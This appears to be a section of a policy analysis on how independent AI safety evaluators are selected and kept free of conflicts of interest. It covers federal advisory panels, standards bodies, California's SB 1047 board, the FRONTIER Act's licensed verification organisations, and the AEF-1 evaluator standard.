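The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most outside panels that advise federal agencies. It requires each panel's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the work the panel has to do. Panels normally meet in public, and neither special interests nor the appointing official may inappropriately influence their advice. If an agency asked a panel to recommend risk thresholds for AI, critics could use the Act to object to a panel made up entirely of Coefficient Giving's grantees.

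The balance requirement is weak in practice because the agency largely decides which points of view matter. The Act doesn't say, for example, whether a panel on loss of control needs a member who thinks loss of control is impossible. Federal courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce the requirement. The Act also covers only advice, so it wouldn't apply to a government employee who designs tests, as Paul Christiano did, or to a private firm that a developer hires.

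The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology falls under the Act, and its 2026 membership shows how much freedom the appointing official has. Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) counts one scientist and 12 technology executives and investors among the first appointees. The 12 include Marc Andreessen, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had urged lawmakers in December 2025 not to let states regulate AI. David Sacks is co-chair.

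The Revolving Door Project campaigns against corporate influence. Its count understates the council's technical knowledge, since some of the executives trained as scientists or engineers. The council also doesn't set safety standards. Still, if a president chose a standards panel this way, nobody could call it a panel of effective altruists, but most of its members would have money at stake in the result.

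### Standards bodies

The White House budget office has a policy, OMB Circular A-119, that tells agencies to use standards from private "voluntary consensus" bodies where practical instead of writing their own. To qualify, a body has to meet five conditions:

- Openness: interested parties can take part.
- Balance: no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures and gives people enough notice to prepare objections.
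- Appeal: someone impartial hears complaints that the body broke its procedures.
- Consensus: members reach general agreement after trying to resolve objections, though they need not be unanimous.

Under these conditions, a few safety researchers could not impose a threshold of 1 in 100,000 without first answering the developers' objections. The appeal covers only unfair procedure, not a standard that is simply too strict. The process is also slow and favours people whose employers will pay them to attend meetings for years.

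In Europe, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is writing standards that companies can use to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In early 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of the committee. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten represented civil society. These figures exaggerate the companies' power, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes, but the people who turn up to draft a standard have a lot of influence over its wording.

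Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body for AI in July 2026. Developers would probably accept such a body's tests more readily than a regulator's, and the body could easily find people who understand frontier models. But if the companies controlled the votes, it would do much less to answer the commercial version of the charge, since they could write rules that suited them and burdened smaller rivals. The circular's ban on domination by one interest would be a sensible minimum for such a body.

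### A board in California and auditors in Illinois

California's SB 1047 went further than most bills in specifying who would be represented. The final version, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Leaders of the legislature would have chosen the other four, including two academics who specialise in AI.

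The board would have approved state regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should work, as well as guidance on preventing severe harm. Only one seat was reserved for an AI safety expert, who would have needed four allies for a majority. Reserved seats don't guarantee a mix of opinions, because an academic or a weapons expert may belong to the same community. But reserving seats and splitting appointments between the governor and legislature both make it harder for one official to fill the whole board with friends.

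The bill also led to a dispute about a conflict of interest. The political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. Since the bill would have made developers hire outside auditors every year, critics said he stood to profit from it. Hendrycks announced in July 2024 that he would give up his shares. This addressed his financial interest, at some cost to him, but he still believed that AI might cause a catastrophe, so critics who objected to that belief had no reason to be satisfied.

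In vetoing the bill, Newsom objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use. His stated reasons did not include the board's make-up.

Illinois has since passed SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so there is no record yet of whom the companies hire or how strict those auditors are. There may never be one, because SB 315 is among the state laws that the federal FRONTIER Act is meant to pre-empt, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If the bill passes, its own rules on auditors will matter more, because states will have less freedom to try different ones.

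### What the FRONTIER Act leaves to experts

Elected officials can reduce the experts' power by setting the risk threshold and the rule for handling uncertainty themselves and asking the experts only to estimate the risk. Voters would then know whom to blame for a threshold that was too strict or too loose.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would partly meet the charge. It defines acceptable risk mitigation as mitigation sufficient to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would apply this cost-benefit test, which has no fixed threshold, to the largest developers.

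The test would be lenient for many disasters. A 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 billion, roughly the least damage the bill counts as catastrophic, is an expected loss of $10 million, and the benefits of a popular model would easily exceed that. But if a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the model's benefits are worth $50 billion, the model would pass only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 200. An IVO would therefore pass the model if it put the chance at 1 in 100,000 and fail it if it put the chance at 1 in 100.

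The result for human extinction would also depend on the evaluator's ethics. A longtermist who counts the loss of all future generations might conclude that no benefit justifies even a tiny risk, while an evaluator who counts only people alive today would estimate a much smaller loss. Critics of effective altruism have good reason to worry about this. Congress could remove the problem by specifying, in a sentence or two, whose losses count and how to value them.

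Even a hostile IVO could not ban a model. It would report to the government and the developer at least every six months and recommend changes. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but only the secretary could suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

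The government would therefore bear the burden of proof when it stops a model, whereas an affirmative safety requirement puts that burden on the developer. Putting the burden on the government answers the prediction of a ban better than any rule about who works for an IVO, though people who want developers to prove safety first will think it concedes too much.

The Commerce Department would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, report its sources of funding, audit its own staff for conflicts of interest and submit its test methods for approval. The department would set the detailed rules after publishing a draft for public comment. It could also form expert panels on particular risks to advise it on granting and revoking licences. The Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance requirement would probably apply to those panels.

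All these conditions concern independence from the industry. A donor who owned no AI shares but was sure that AI would kill everyone could fund an IVO without obviously breaking any of them.

The bill gives IVOs reasons to be strict and reasons to be lenient. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Wrongly faulting a safe model is not among the listed grounds for revocation, so the revocation rules favour strictness. But the developer would choose which licensed IVO to hire, and would have good reason to avoid one known for being harsh. IVOs would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which makes it less risky for them to pass a model.

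Supporters see the choice of IVO as a strength. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praises the bill for building a competitive market. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, favours relying on the industry's specialists while Commerce sets the licensing criteria. Competition would make it harder for one community to control every verdict, but it would also let developers look for a lenient IVO. The licence is the main protection against this, and its effectiveness depends heavily on how strictly Commerce enforces it.

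OpenAI has endorsed the plan for independent reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). The commercial version of the charge would predict this support, since a rich company can afford the rule, but the IVO requirement would burden OpenAI and not its small rivals. It applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill has sponsors from both parties and was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

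### The evaluators' own standard

Until Congress acts, developers and evaluators mostly decide for themselves what independence means. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord of September 2026 as voluntary. The accord commits the companies to outside assessments of their safety controls, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from formal qualifications, but anyone can check that the accord lacks these definitions.

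The evaluators have tried to fill the gap with a standard called AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025 with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce, one of the groups the standard covers, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Professions often write their own ethics codes, and evaluators know where the pressure on them comes from, but they also have an interest in a code they can pass.

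Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 has serious gaps. He notes that it is about 19 pages long, while the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one, and that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI. The length is not a fault in itself. The narrow references are more worrying, because other fields had already solved some of the problems he finds in AEF-1.

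| What AEF-1 covers | What Bak-Coleman says it misses | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers | Count ties from the previous four years, as the journal PNAS does, and add job talks |
| Control of the evaluator by the developer under review | Control by a rival developer | Let people with ties to a competitor discuss the findings but not vote, as two American heart associations do |
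| Potential conflicts in general, with specific attention to a spouse's shares | Other relatives, friends and colleagues | Ask about close relationships by name |
| The terms of the current evaluation | The developer's power to refuse access next time | Guarantee access by law |
| The evaluator's own finances | Donors' stakes in AI companies | Publish large donors' holdings |

Bak-Coleman's objection about employment is the best documented. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" because it covers only whether staff work for the developer at the same time. That answer was accurate but almost useless, since a reader who relied on the checklist would have missed the talks. METR disclosed them elsewhere, and those disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source, but a less candid organization could have given the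 same answer without disclosing the talks at all.

He also cites a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o, and a former OpenAI employee who worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Neither example shows bias, and an old consulting job is a weaker tie than a pending offer. A rule that counted recent ties would at least let readers decide how much those ties mattered.

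The objection about rivals rests on a more speculative case. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not forbid the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small investor rarely controls a company, so disclosure may be enough here, but a rival's controlling stake would be a good reason to disqualify an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, because its rule for annual compliance audits would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic while Anthropic held shares in it, but doesn't expressly cover an audit of OpenAI.

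Personal ties are harder to write rules for. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts could cover a sister's shares or a close friendship, but Bak-Coleman complains that no specific question on the checklist would reveal them. A general duty depends on evaluators noticing their own conflicts, which people are bad at. Specific questions would help, although evaluators in such a small field might have to disclose so many friendships that readers would stop paying attention.

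Disclosure does least to address an evaluator's dependence on the developer for future access. An evaluator can admit that it hopes to come back next year, but admitting this doesn't remove the incentive. The FRONTIER Act would improve on disclosure by giving IVOs a legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and by requiring them to report any limits on what they saw. A developer could still hire a different IVO next time. Commerce could reduce the threat of replacement by assigning IVOs itself, or by making developers keep the same one for several years.

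The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks companies for somewhat more than AEF-1's checklist. It says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with a frontier developer. It also asks companies to use several evaluators with different viewpoints and to let them explain where their conclusions differ. This last request is the only part of either document that does much to address the ideological version of the charge. Even if AEF-1 were perfectly enforced, a developer could still hire several evaluators who all think alike.

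### Conditions that would exclude METR

Congress could choose much stricter conditions. In November 2026, ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, described draft rules for IVOs that they had heard about from people involved in writing a bill. Under these rules, an IVO would have to be for-profit. It could not hire people from frontier laboratories until some time after they had left, even if they owned no shares, and it could not take money from funders tied to those laboratories.

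This is a second-hand account of conversations at an event whose rules forbade naming the speakers. No published text exists to compare it with, and the conditions may never appear in a bill. They are still worth examining because each one responds to a complaint critics have made in public.

The for-profit condition is the hardest to defend. According to ethanelasky, its supporters argued that an evaluation company backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, would be better than METR. But only a few developers are large enough to need an IVO, so a company that depended on their fees would have trouble refusing any of them. Y Combinator also has connections, since Sam Altman ran it until 2019. A for-profit company might be less likely to share effective altruists' beliefs, but a law could require different opinions without requiring companies to be for-profit.

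Cooling-off periods have a better record, and accounting has used one since the Enron scandal. But the accounting rule mainly delays auditors who want to join their clients, while the reported draft would delay laboratory staff who want to become evaluators. The draft would not cover evaluators who hope to join a company they are assessing, and they have the stronger reason to please it. A better rule would make evaluators wait before joining a company they had assessed. It would also bar former employees from assessing their old employer's models for a year or two, though they could assess other companies' models in the meantime.

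The ban on money from funders tied to AI companies is a response to Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. ethanelasky thinks it might exclude any organisation that Coefficient Giving supports. A broad version could also exclude groups funded by other AI investors, including Eric Schmidt. That would be consistent, but it would remove money from a field with few other sources. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* looked at 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. It found that the developers had done 68% of the evaluations internally, and that a small set of recurring funders paid for the outside evaluators.

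ethanelasky's main objection is that the conditions might exclude METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire, though not every condition would affect each of them. Developers could then hire a less capable IVO with the government's approval and escape blame for not choosing the best. The warning comes from someone in the AI safety community who wants its best-known researchers to keep investigating incidents, so it isn't neutral. It is still a fair point, because a licence would tell the public that an evaluator was good enough.

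The FRONTIER Act would make the exclusion difficult to avoid. An IVO could subcontract specialised work, but only to subcontractors that met the same conflict-of-interest rules. If METR failed those rules, a large consulting firm with a licence could not hire METR to do the difficult tests.

### Independence and competence

An evaluator who lacks experience can mislead the public as badly as one with a conflict of interest. In the earlier example, the evaluator with a stake in the company passed six in ten dangerous models, and its approval left a listener only 60% confident that a model was safe. Suppose a new firm has no ties to anyone and recognises safe models equally well, but passes half of all dangerous ones because its staff don't know where to look. Its approval should leave the same listener 64% confident, so replacing the conflicted expert with this firm gains almost nothing.

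Using both the expert and the beginner would help more. If both pass the model and their mistakes are unrelated, the listener should be 73% confident. The gain would be smaller if the beginner copied the expert's tests, so they would have to work separately.

The usual rules for competence make the trade-off worse, because they favour people from the community that critics distrust. The FRONTIER Act would require its annual compliance auditors to have experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, most of whom have worked at AI companies or safety groups. Desai says good assessments need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to check a company's controls and records. A mixed team could include METR's researchers without letting them decide the whole assessment.

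Regulators can also apply conflict rules to individuals before they exclude whole organisations. An evaluator married to an Anthropic employee could stay out of Anthropic's assessment while colleagues did it. If nobody else had the skill, the regulator could publish a waiver that named the conflict and explained why the person was needed, as the FDA does for its advisers. Recusing individuals would not work for a firm whose whole income depended on one developer, because every employee would share the conflict.

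More neutral money would make stricter rules practical. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, providing the first money. An evaluator could then annoy one company without losing all its income, but would still depend on the industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer picked their own. That would do more for independence, provided that the clearinghouse's board was balanced between camps, as a standards panel would need to be.

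The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. The centre belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, but Bak-Coleman treats it as one of the few members outside the network that grew with effective altruist funding. The warning applies equally to a panel of safety researchers who look only for catastrophes and to a licensed firm that checks for very little.

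Appeals could correct both mistaken failures and mistaken passes. A developer that failed an assessment could ask for a second one by an evaluator with different funders and staff, while outside scientists or state officials could challenge a pass. If only developers could appeal, they would keep asking until an evaluator passed them. Commerce could also look for mistakes under the FRONTIER Act, which lets it order extra assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. It could have a second IVO repeat a random tenth of all assessments without seeing the original verdict, then publish how often the two disagreed and which was stricter.
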